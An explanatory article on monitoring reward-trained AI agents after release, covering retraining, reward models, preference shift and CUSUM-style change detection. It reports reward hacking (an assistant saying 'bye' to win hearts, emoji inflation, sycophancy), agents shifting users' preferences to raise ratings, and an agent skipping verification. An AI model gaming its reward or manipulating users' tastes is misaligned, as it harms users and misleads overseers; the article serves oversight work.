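# Monitoring deployed reinforcement learning agents that interact with people: what to track after release and who is responsible

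## How agents trained by reward are released and updated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Unlike supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, it requires only a way to score the system's behaviour. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, video recommendations, phone apps that decide when to remind someone to exercise, and most of the chatbots and coding assistants in wide use. Many of these systems interact directly with people, whose reactions can be used in the next round of training. Monitoring a system after release means checking whether it still behaves as its makers intended while its users, its tasks and often the system itself change.

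### From a reaction to a reward

For example, a person might ask a chat assistant for help with a difficult email and tap the thumbs-up on its draft. Software records the tap as a 1. In the next training run, an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make similar drafts slightly more probable, and it does the same for millions of other taps. The tap roughly reflects what the person thought at that moment, and nothing in this process checks whether the email was any good.

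The assistant is an agent, a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them; in a language model, the policy is the model itself. The number is called the reward signal. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, which the user gives on purpose, while implicit feedback comes from what the user does, such as undoing an edit or closing the app.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the appeal of reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. An engineer could write a policy by hand, such as always showing the topic a viewer most often watches to the end, but this soon gets boring and never tries anything new. With reinforcement learning, the engineer only has to name a reward, such as total watch time, and the algorithm finds a policy by trial and error. But people presumably do not open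 an app to spend as long as possible in it, so from the first day the reward does not fully match what it stands in for.

An action can also backfire later. The usual target of training is therefore the cumulative reward, a sum over a run of steps in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and n is the last step counted, known as the horizon. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Suppose a coding assistant makes a hasty fix that earns a reward of 1 now and a reward of −2 two steps later, when the program breaks. If γ is 0.9, the total is 1 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.62, so training discourages the fix. If γ is 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.5, so training encourages the fix even though it does the same harm.

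### Training a language model on several rewards

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) applies this vocabulary to chatbots. The conversation so far is the situation, the reply is the action, and the person's next message is the environment's response. In practice the horizon is often very short. When Meta trained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, the team held the earlier conversation fixed and scored only the final reply (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). The score did not directly include the reply's effects five messages or a week later.

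OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process for ChatGPT, which follows a fairly standard order. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals may cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

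*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the reward weights used in an experiment on Meta's AI assistant. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. A third signal, the predicted chance that a user would put a heart ("Love") on the reply, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three otherwise identical models. Adding a reward reduces the existing rewards' share of the total even if their weights stay the same. With the third signal at 0.3, helpfulness's share fell from 70% to about 54%.

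People cannot score every reply during training, so developers build a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Developers commonly show paid raters two replies and ask which is better. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the estimated probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the raters' choices, but the fit is loose. Nie and colleagues report that one such model at Meta picked the same reply as the raters about 71% of the time when three raters had all agreed, and about 60% of the time when only one person had judged the replies.

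Raters follow written guidelines and may not want the same things as the public, so Han and colleagues trained their heart-predicting model on feedback from real users. This feedback was also distorted, since only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and the hearts clustered in companionable chats and at the end of conversations.

### What can change after release

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. After release, they can stay fixed, change every few weeks or months, or change more or less continually.

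Deployed agents normally run with fixed weights, according to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), because each update needs training equipment and a fresh round of safety tests, and may damage older skills. Their behaviour still changes, because a language model's output depends on both its weights and its context. The context is everything the model receives as input: the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), the conversation, results from tools such as a search engine, and notes from earlier sessions. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes this effect in agents with a memory, whose policy changes because the memory changes.

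Memory can greatly change how an agent performs, even when its weights stay the same. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. When the agent could reread its own earlier attempts, its success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, but it also began to skip inspecting and verifying the current task. Tracking only the success rate would not have revealed this. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment on simulated bank customers, an agent that stored lessons from corrections succeeded 2.6 times as often as the same agent without a memory, and lessons stored by one model also helped a different model. However, the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the corrections in their test were always right, whereas corrections in an office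 are sometimes wrong.

An operator can change the system prompt faster than any other part of an agent. When a new ChatGPT model misbehaved in April 2025, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night, then began replacing the model on Monday, which took about a day. The serving software, which runs the model and passes text in and out, also affects behavior by setting how much randomness goes into each word, how much of a long conversation the model receives, and sometimes which of several models answers. Even if the operator changes none of this, there is drift, meaning that the same policy gives different results because users bring new tasks or the websites an agent reads change.

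**Periodic retraining.** Everything above still applies, but the model's weights also change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Meta released eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. In each round, according to Nie and colleagues, Meta's team sampled conversations from the live product and had people rate replies. The team then trained new reward models and several checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and compared the most promising with the current version in an A/B test, in which users receive one or the other at random.

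The reward model also has to change from round to round, because it quickly becomes less accurate on newer data. A reward model that Meta trained on ratings up to late September 2024 matched raters' choices 72.5% of the time on that batch and 57.2% on a batch from October. Guessing would score 50%. So when a new version behaves differently, the cause may be new conversations, new ratings, a new reward model or a new weighting, and usually several of these have changed at once.

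Retraining can act like reinforcement learning even when nobody has written down a reward. People publish the chatbot output they find useful and throw the rest away. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) argues that if the next model trains on what they published, their selection works as a hidden reward. The paper points out that GPT-3.5 trained on web text that included GPT-3 output users had selected, and warns that this kind of reward is hard to control.

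**Continual retraining.** Shortening the retraining cycle lets developers train on fresher prompts, which can increase use. Meta trained the same checkpoint twice, once on prompts from conversations with its latest model and once on prompts from conversations with older versions. Training on the fresher prompts led to 10.6% more use per active user. The most extreme case so far is real-time RL at Cursor, which makes programming software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Simpler systems, such as those that choose advertisements, can adjust after every few responses.

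When an agent keeps learning after release, the software that turns users' reactions into rewards becomes part of the live product. A mistake in how it counts an undone edit can change how the agent treats users the same day. Versions are also harder to compare, since there may have been thirty in the past week, and a log is of little use afterwards if it does not record which checkpoint produced each reply. Gilbert and colleagues note in their white paper on the video app that a policy trained once on old data has less opportunity for reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend, but is more exposed to changes in the world since the data were collected.

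### Measures that train and measures that check

Most teams track dozens of metrics, and it matters which of them the system has been trained to raise. In their proposal for Reward Reports, a form of running documentation for such systems, Gilbert and colleagues distinguish performance metrics from oversight metrics. A performance metric is part of the reward, or designers use it to tune the system. Oversight metrics are monitored but kept out of the reward, such as a difference in how well the system serves different demographic groups. A metric's category depends on how it is used, so a thumbs-up rate that a team only monitors is an oversight metric, but it becomes a performance metric if someone adds it to the reward.

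A score becomes less useful as a check once an agent is trained on it, as the heart experiment shows. Before it was used in training, the score predicting whether users would react with a heart closely tracked the real rate. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, none directly optimised for hearts, the correlation between the average score and that rate was 0.95. But in the data behind the score, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people give hearts when they say goodbye. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the assistant also learned to say "bye" more often. When the score was given its highest weight in training, hearts rose by 28%, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Some conversations ended with the assistant repeatedly saying goodbye to a user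 who had not asked to leave.

The score still predicted hearts, but more hearts no longer meant a better assistant, and no chart of hearts could have shown this.

A reward model trained on user conversations overrated version 12 of Meta's character model. It preferred version 12 to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts, while successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. But the share of days on which people used the characters barely changed (+0.05%), and use per active user fell by 2.9%. Two other measures had already shown signs of a problem. A reward model trained on internal testers' conversations preferred the new version only 43.7% of the time, and emoji use had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues then capped the win rate at 65% and changed the rating guidelines and training data to reduce emoji use. These changes were sensible, but they also made the emoji count a performance metric,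 so a later fall in emojis is less informative than it would have been before.

Using a measure only to choose which of five checkpoints to release puts far less optimization pressure on it than the roughly ten thousand training steps in the heart experiment, so the measure will probably become unreliable more slowly. Gilbert and colleagues' definition still rightly counts it as a performance metric.

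### Who can see what

The developer trains the system and the deployer puts it to use. They may be the same company, as with ChatGPT, or a bank may deploy a model that someone else developed. The user interacts with the agent directly. An affected third party doesn't interact with it directly but experiences the results of what it does, such as a person who receives an email that an agent wrote, or a video maker who turns to outrage because a recommendation system favours it. A regulator is a public body with some power to ask questions.

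| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training records, reward weights, test results; logs of conversations on its own servers | Logs from copies that others run; what people do after the conversation |
| Deployer | Its own system prompt, tools, memory and logs; the weights, if it runs an open model itself | Training data and reward signals |
| User | Their own conversations; published release notes | The system prompt, the exact checkpoint, other users' results |
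| Affected third party | Consequences | Often, that an agent was involved at all |
| Regulator | Public documents, complaints, whatever the law lets it demand | Most internal records, unless it demands them |

Most deployers reach a model through an interface on the developer's servers. Gilbert and colleagues note that the model can change while the interface stays the same, so a deployer may learn of an update only from its own customers. Users have even less information. OpenAI admitted that it did not announce its April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little detail. Most third parties have no logs, and harm to them may appear far from the product. Gilbert and colleagues' white paper therefore gives civil society groups a role alongside regulators, since these groups are better placed to notice when one part of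 the population is faring worse.

Tablan and colleagues suggest that organisations that must keep their data in-house run an open model on their own machines. A company that does this has the weights and all the logs, but the training records remain with the developer, which has no logs. Explaining why the agent changed may require both the logs and the training records.

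## Theory: why a rising reward can hide a problem

An agent's average reward may rise after an update because the agent is serving people better, because it has found an easier way to earn reward, or because its users have come to want something else. All three can produce the same chart, so it helps to know how each happens and what else to measure to tell them apart.

### Three kinds of feedback

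Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, and their simplest example is a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off by a fixed rule. This is control feedback, which runs from observation to action. A smart thermostat also adjusts the rule, for example by switching the furnace on earlier if the room has been getting too cold. This is behaviour feedback, which runs from experience to the policy. If enough homes install smart thermostats, people's idea of a comfortable home may change, and so may electricity demand across a region. This is exogenous feedback, in which the world around the system changes in response to it.

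In a chatbot that people use to write job applications, control feedback is the model turning a CV and a job advert into a letter. A monitor can check this by running a fixed set of CVs and adverts through one version of the model and counting the claims in the letters that the CVs do not support.

Behaviour feedback begins when users' ratings enter training or when engineers rewrite the system prompt because of complaints. If applicants like letters that exaggerate their experience, the next version will exaggerate more. The monitor therefore has to repeat the same test on every version and record which ratings and reward weights went into each.

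Exogenous feedback might occur when employers receive so many polished letters that they stop reading them. The letters would be as good as before but would no longer get anyone an interview, and conversation logs would not show this. Someone would have to ask applicants weeks later how their applications went. Comparing them with people who wrote their own letters would not help much, since employers would have stopped reading those too. It would be better to compare them with applicants in a trade or region where few people use chatbots. The thumbs-up rate could keep rising throughout, because applicants rate a letter before any employer has seen it.

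Exogenous feedback differs from other causes of drift because the system itself triggers it. Gilbert and colleagues think some of it is unavoidable, since no reward can cover every effect on the world, and they point out that even a model with fixed weights can cause it. It is also hard to measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated, looking for ones that risked giving people false beliefs or leading them to hand over decisions about their own values. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, could not say why. New models had come out, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or fewer may have complained about basic errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated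 sample.

In a white paper, Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible if someone starts watching violent extremist videos and a recommender system learns to show them nothing else. Responsibility is harder to assign if the recommendations have also changed what the person wants to watch.

### When an agent changes what users want

Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed rule for scoring what happens. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change that state. There are then at least two ways to add up ten days of use:

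By the ratings: R(x₁, θ₁) + R(x₂, θ₂) + … + R(x₁₀, θ₁₀)

By the original tastes: R(x₁, θ₀) + R(x₂, θ₀) + … + R(x₁₀, θ₀)

Here xₜ is what happens on day t, θₜ is the person's state on that day, and θ₀ is their state before the agent did anything.

Suppose a video app tries two policies. Policy A recommends the kind of thing the user already likes. It earns 0.7 a day and leaves the user's tastes alone. Policy B pushes angry political videos. It earns 0.4 a day for two days while the user's tastes change, then 0.9 a day. The original tastes would score B at 0.3 throughout. (The ratings on the first two days are slightly higher than that because the tastes have already begun to shift.)

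| | Days 1–2 | Days 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, by either measure | 0.7 a day | 0.7 a day | 7.0 |
| Policy B, by the ratings | 0.4 a day | 0.9 a day | 8.0 |
| Policy B, by the original tastes | 0.3 a day | 0.3 a day | 3.0 |

B has the higher total when measured by the ratings (8.0 to 7.0) but the lower total when measured by the user's original tastes (3.0 to 7.0). The ratings from day three onwards are sincere, since the user does enjoy the videos by then. But we cannot use them to decide which total is right, because B produced the tastes behind them.

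The result also depends on how long the comparison runs. After five days each policy has a total of 3.5, so an A/B test that stops on day four favours A and one that stops on day ten favours B. The longer test therefore favours the policy that is worse by the original tastes, even though people usually trust longer tests more. On a chart, B's two bad days followed by a high plateau would look like users getting used to a new version.

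Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which the agent can switch a person from one state to another, permanently and with certainty. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than without it, then every policy that maximises the ratings over a long enough horizon makes the switch. In the example, the average is 0.9 after the switch and 0.7 without it. The theorem is about which policy earns the most, and a real training run might never find that policy. Training that scores only a single reply, as Meta's did, is much less likely to reward a plan whose benefit comes on day three.

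A short horizon doesn't remove the problem, though. Clickbait earns a click now but reduces the user's trust in the site later, so only an agent that looks just one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how much chatbots change what people want. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk for four weeks to versions of a model that varied in how much they behaved like a friend. At first people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But the friendly versions also made people sadder when the conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship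 in future, with no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Counting return visits would measure people's growing attachment but not their declining enjoyment.

User ratings can also miss harm. Sharma and colleagues found that the conversations they had flagged as risky received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, and often regretted it, scored well below average. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal harm that the user has noticed, but people who have come to believe something false generally don't know it. The data are observational, so they don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

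### Whose judgement should count

The numbers don't describe what the agent did, so they can't show whether the user's original tastes are the right standard. Suppose policy B belongs to an exercise app whose user hates running. The reminders annoy him for two days, and then he starts to enjoy running. His original tastes would still score every run at 0.3, but few people would judge the policy by that score alone. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, which they can retell so that the influence looks welcome without changing the mathematics.

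Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a fault in each. Adding up the ratings as the person gives them favours B. Judging the whole period by the person's final tastes is worse, because the sum then leaves out their early objections. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models resembles judging by final tastes, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

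Relying on people's original tastes can trap them in those tastes. If a client starts with unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot that optimises for what he wanted at the start will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Relying on original tastes also doesn't rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it, so an agent that served his original wish would make him miserable.

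Another option is to use the tastes the person would have developed without the agent. This allows for ordinary change, but not for helping anyone improve beyond it. A stricter version forbids the agent from changing how those tastes develop at all, which leaves it nothing to do in most of the paper's examples. An agent that looks only one step ahead would choose A, by 0.7 to 0.4, but would also serve clickbait. The designers could also declare one set of preferences correct, but someone would have to choose which.

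Under the most cautious of the eight, a policy is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no agent, whatever tastes they might come to have. If the user, with their original tastes, would score a day without the app at 0.5, then B fails by 3.0 to 5.0. But the exercise app also fails with the same numbers.

Later work mostly tries to separate good changes of mind from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences, such as those that come from considering all the information, and perhaps ignore others. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. They want people to endorse changes on reflection and systems to stay within limits on manipulation. Endorsement works well as a test for the exercise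 app, since the runner can look back and say he is glad. It works less well for the angry videos, because a viewer's changed beliefs may lead them to endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran also note that asking people about their preferences can alter them, so a survey isn't a neutral check.

No formula seems likely to settle which self is right, but a monitoring team can still estimate both totals and treat a wide gap between them as a reason for people to look at what the agent is doing.

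### The argument for never-ending learning

Other researchers worry more about agents that stop learning. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) criticise what they call "train-then-fix", the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it at release, and retraining it when its performance has fallen too far.

The world meanwhile changes in four ways. The agent's own actions change it. For example, when the ride-hailing company Lyft sends a driver across town, it changes which drivers are free for the next request. Conditions also change independently of the agent, with the seasons, the market or wear in a machine. Goals change when a regulator adds a safety rule or a company revises its priorities. Finally, the agent encounters situations it never met in training, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible.

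An agent with limited data and computing power cannot find the best policy for a world much larger than itself. If it still receives a reward after release, it can use that reward to find where its current policy falls short, and it performs worse than it could if it ignores the reward. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to this situation, which they call "measurable deployment". The argument does not apply to a checkers program that has solved the game, because that program has nothing left to learn.

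A simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts illustrates the argument. Policies frozen along the way stopped pushing hard enough to raise the pendulum, while a policy that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. Two products serve as further examples. Cursor's code-completion tool, which learns from new user data about every two hours, made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's matching system added over $30 million a year in revenue and shortened waiting times.

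These are good reasons to learn from live data, but they are weaker evidence that learning should never stop, since the product results don't show how much continual updates add over, say, monthly ones. The acceptance rate is also the kind of signal that such a tool learns from. Lyft's result is more convincing because several measures improved together and the company tested the system by switching between policies in live use. The pendulum has no preferences for the agent to change, and the agent's reward depends directly on whether the pendulum is upright.

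Behdin and colleagues answer several objections:

- **Companies already retrain their models.** They accept that this can count as continual learning if the agent itself triggers the updates. Usually people decide when to retrain, which limits the agent to what those people notice.
- **Good training before release is enough.** It gives the agent a better start, they reply, but covers only the conditions that the training included. They leave open whether a language model could adapt well enough through its context alone.
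- **Some tasks never change.** Even a factory robot that repeats one movement loses accuracy as its joints wear.
- **The reward may be rare, late or missing.** They largely concede this. Their position applies where a signal "exists and can be trusted".
- **Fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them thoroughly.** They reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes, or else needs people to step in, and that a learning agent could adapt to new safety rules.

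The last reply shows that a fixed policy won't stay safe forever, but it doesn't show that a changing policy is safer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model that keeps learning could drift from safe to unsafe behaviour, either because malicious users feed it bad data or because it accidentally loses its safety training.

The larger difficulty is that the argument holds only if the signal can be trusted. Behdin and colleagues' example of an agent changing its surroundings is a recommendation system that changes its users' preferences. They take this as a reason to keep learning, while Carroll and colleagues take it as a reason to doubt the reward that the learning would use. Behdin and colleagues list click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, even though policy B would increase clicks. Their argument is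 strong for a rusting joint, fairly strong for matching drivers with riders, and weak for a chatbot that people confide in.

### Monitoring an agent that keeps changing

Behdin and colleagues advise engineers to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than as separate versions. They also advise keeping a fallback policy in case the agent misbehaves, and continually checking safety limits and performance. The advice on checkpoints and the advice on fallbacks are in tension, since a fallback is only useful if somebody has saved and tested a particular version.

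Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their set-up, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and makes none of the others worse by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and each update to a chatbot raises user approval slightly while lowering the accuracy of its answers by half a point. Every update passes, but after thirty updates, which takes about six days at one every five hours, accuracy has fallen by 15 points. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", and it occurred regularly under simple approval rules in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

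Comparing every update with the original version would catch the decline at the third update, when the loss reaches 1.5 points. But this rule would also let an agent improve for a year and then lose all its gains. Feng and colleagues designed stricter rules that limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates, but they assumed that the patients and the data stayed the same. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that this protection depends on that assumption, and Behdin and colleagues' four sources of change all violate it. A score from March is weak evidence of how the March version would do in September. To find out, a team has to run the March version again on September's conversations.

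After each update, some earlier safety tests may also no longer apply. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, states, "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." At one update every five hours, people can't repeat every test by hand, so either the tests have to run automatically or the updates have to be less frequent.

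The reward is a poor substitute for those tests because continual learning trains the agent to increase it, whether or not users benefit. Suppose one update in ten harms users, and the reward rises after 90% of the helpful updates and 80% of the harmful ones. If the reward rises after an update, the chance that the update was harmful drops only from 10% to 9%. If the reward falls, that chance increases to 18%. A fall therefore deserves attention, and statistical tests can help detect one, but a rise is almost no evidence that the update was harmless.

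The agent's actions also affect which data it collects. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes this in predictive policing, where software decides where to send patrols and then retrains on the crimes they observe. The software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. The reward looks good because the system rarely gathers evidence from anywhere else.

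One partial remedy is to keep a random group of users on a frozen version for several months while the others get updates. Both groups experience the same seasons and news, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the updates. Each user has to stay on one version, because if someone switches between versions, any change the new one makes to their tastes will also affect how they rate the old one. The frozen group would still need urgent safety fixes, and would miss out on real improvements.

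Such a group can also help recover the missing total in the video example. Users who stayed with policy A still have roughly their original tastes, so the company could show some of them a sample of what B now recommends. They would rate it about 0.3, while B's own users rated it 0.9.

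## Statistical tests for a change in reward over time

A fall in reward may be chance, because each day's average comes from a limited number of ratings. Suppose a chat assistant receives 1,000 ratings a day on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.45, which is about the spread of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scored as 1 and 0. The standard error, which is the typical gap between one day's average and the true average, is 0.45/√1,000, or about 0.014. If an update lowers the true average to 0.68, the fall is about 1.4 standard errors, and a daily average of 0.68 or lower would occur about one day in twelve even without the update.

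Adding up the evidence from several days detects a fall in reward faster than waiting for a single very bad day. If the team waited for a daily average below 0.661, which would happen by chance only about once a year, it would take eleven days on average to detect a real fall to 0.68.

### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, known as CUSUM, in 1954. To look for a fall, a program does three things each day:

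1. It calculates how many standard errors the day's average xₙ is below the baseline: zₙ = (0.70 − xₙ)/0.0142.
2. It updates a running total, which starts at zero: Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k).
3. It raises an alarm if Sₙ is greater than a threshold h.

The allowance k pulls the total back towards zero while nothing is wrong. The total can't go below zero, so a month of high rewards can't offset a later week of low ones. The best allowance is half the fall that the team wants to catch, here 1.4/2 = 0.7. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that, with this allowance, no other test with equally rare false alarms has a shorter average delay in detecting a fall of that size, provided the data are independent and normally distributed.

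In this invented example, the threshold is 3 and the true average falls to 0.68 on day 4:

| Day | Average rating | Standard errors below 0.70 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.84 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.704 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 1.19 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 2.25 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 0.691 | 0.63 | 1.98 |
| 7 | 0.677 | 1.62 | 2.89 |
| 8 | 0.679 | 1.48 | 3.67 (alarm) |

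No single day was bad enough to stand out. The day after the last zero is also an estimate of when the fall began, so the team can look up day 4 in its release log.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the two competing aims of any such test: rare false alarms and a short delay after a real change. For CUSUM, a formula by the statistician David Siegmund, which Chen, Yang and Yao (2018) give in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, approximates both. The average number of days until an alarm is

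L ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1)/(2d²), with b = h + 1.166

Here d is the average amount added to the total each day. It is −0.7 while the true average stays at 0.70, and about 1.4 − 0.7 = +0.7 after the fall. With a threshold of 3, the formula gives 341 days between false alarms and 4.9 days to detect the fall. With a threshold of 5, it gives about 5,700 days (nearly 16 years) and 7.7 days. The approximation is good enough for this purpose. At an allowance of 0.75 and a threshold of 3, it gives 454 days between false alarms, compared with 443 in the more exact table in *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the SAS statistics software.

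Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms about four times rarer but delays detection by about another day and a half. This is worthwhile if each false alarm takes engineers a day of work, but not if each day of delay harms people.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) measured how much performance game-playing programs lose when an AI agent's repairs are delayed. In replays of ten-day runs of the Atari game Seaquest, the game changed before day four. Average performance, relative to its level before the change, was 0.35 without the repair agent, 0.81 when a general monitor triggered it, and 0.86 when it was triggered on the day of the change. A simple trigger was enough as long as it reacted to the change, but its benefit was limited by what the agent could repair.

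The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that many software libraries include. *NOMAD* (2025), a paper on choosing models for streams of data, gives the version for a rise. With the signs reversed to look for a fall, it is

mₜ = (x̄₁ − x₁ − δ) + … + (x̄ₜ − xₜ − δ), with an alarm when mₜ − min(m₁, …, mₜ) > λ

Here δ is the allowance, λ is the threshold and x̄ᵢ is the average of all the data up to day i. Subtracting the lowest value so far has the same effect as resetting the total to zero. The main difference from CUSUM is the running average, which means the team doesn't have to choose a baseline. But this average also falls during a slow decline, so a fixed baseline is safer for an agent that may lose a little quality with every update.

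### When ratings depend on one another

The figures above assume that ratings are independent, but people's ratings rarely are. Suppose the 1,000 ratings come from 200 users who leave five each, and any two ratings by the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The true standard error is then about 0.021 instead of 0.014. A team that kept using 0.014, with a threshold of 3, would get a false alarm about every five weeks instead of once a year.

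A day's average reward can also be correlated with the previous day's, which can make false alarms more frequent. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM designed to average 200 observations between false alarms. That average drops to 38 if each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. To correct for this, the team can predict each day's value from the previous days and run the test on the prediction errors, or average the data in blocks. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, uses blocks and reports that a test applied to every sample raised about ten times too many alarms. Daily averages are already blocks, but they don't remove a weekly cycle. If weekend users give lower ratings, the team should compare Saturdays with Saturdays.

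Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed tests that need weaker assumptions. A simple test of this type, applied to each rating as it arrives, updates a total that starts at zero:

Mₙ = (Mₙ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + 0.1 × (0.70 − xₙ))

If the expected next rating, given all the earlier ones, is at least 0.70, the second bracket averages at most 1, so M grows by at most 1 per rating on average. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 365,000, false alarms are therefore at least 365,000 ratings (a year's worth here) apart on average, whatever the distribution of ratings. This guarantee adds little delay. For independent ratings, the fall to 0.68 takes between five and six days to detect. A predictable weekend dip still breaks the guarantee, because the expected rating is then below 0.70.

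### A fall confined to one group

Suppose an update lowers ratings by 0.2 in 2.5% of interactions, perhaps those in one language, and changes nothing elsewhere. For the people affected, this is ten times the earlier fall, but the overall average falls by only 0.005, or 0.35 standard errors. This is less than the allowance of 0.7, so the running total keeps drifting back to zero. With a threshold of 3, an alarm takes about two months on average, and occurs only when a run of low ratings due to chance adds to the real fall.

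The group gives 25 ratings a day, so the standard error is 0.45/√25 = 0.09. The same fall is 2.2 standard errors, and a chart for that group alone detects it in less than three days. If a fraction p of traffic is affected, looking only at that fraction makes the fall 1/√p times as large in standard errors, or 6.3 times as large when p is 2.5%. Some changes are this concentrated. For example, ChatGPT's odd mentions of goblins came disproportionately from one group.

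However, nobody knows in advance which group's reward will fall. If the team divides its traffic into 40 equal groups and runs a chart for each with a threshold of 3, the charts together will give a false alarm every eight or nine days. Raising the threshold to about 5.6 brings this back to roughly one a year, but the affected group's chart then takes four or five days to detect the fall. The extra two days seem acceptable, because the overall chart would miss the fall for two months.

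Dividing the ratings into smaller groups soon stops helping. With 400 groups, each has two or three ratings a day, and a fall of 0.2 is only 0.7 standard errors. Keeping false alarms to one a year would then increase the detection delay to about ten weeks, unless the team retuned the allowance. The groups also have to match the users affected. For example, forty charts split by language won't reveal a problem that affects new users in every language.

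### When each episode contains many rewards

Some agents receive a reward after every action instead of one rating per conversation. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to detect a fall in these rewards when the agent's policy is fixed. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a game or a drive. Episodes may be independent of each other, but the rewards within an episode are not, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a two-dimensional cheetah running as fast as it can, the correlations last for hundreds of the 1,000 steps in an episode. Rewards also vary much more at some steps than at others.

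Taking the mean of each episode avoids the problem of dependence but discards useful information. Greenberg and Mannor instead weight each step:

s = W · X, with W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

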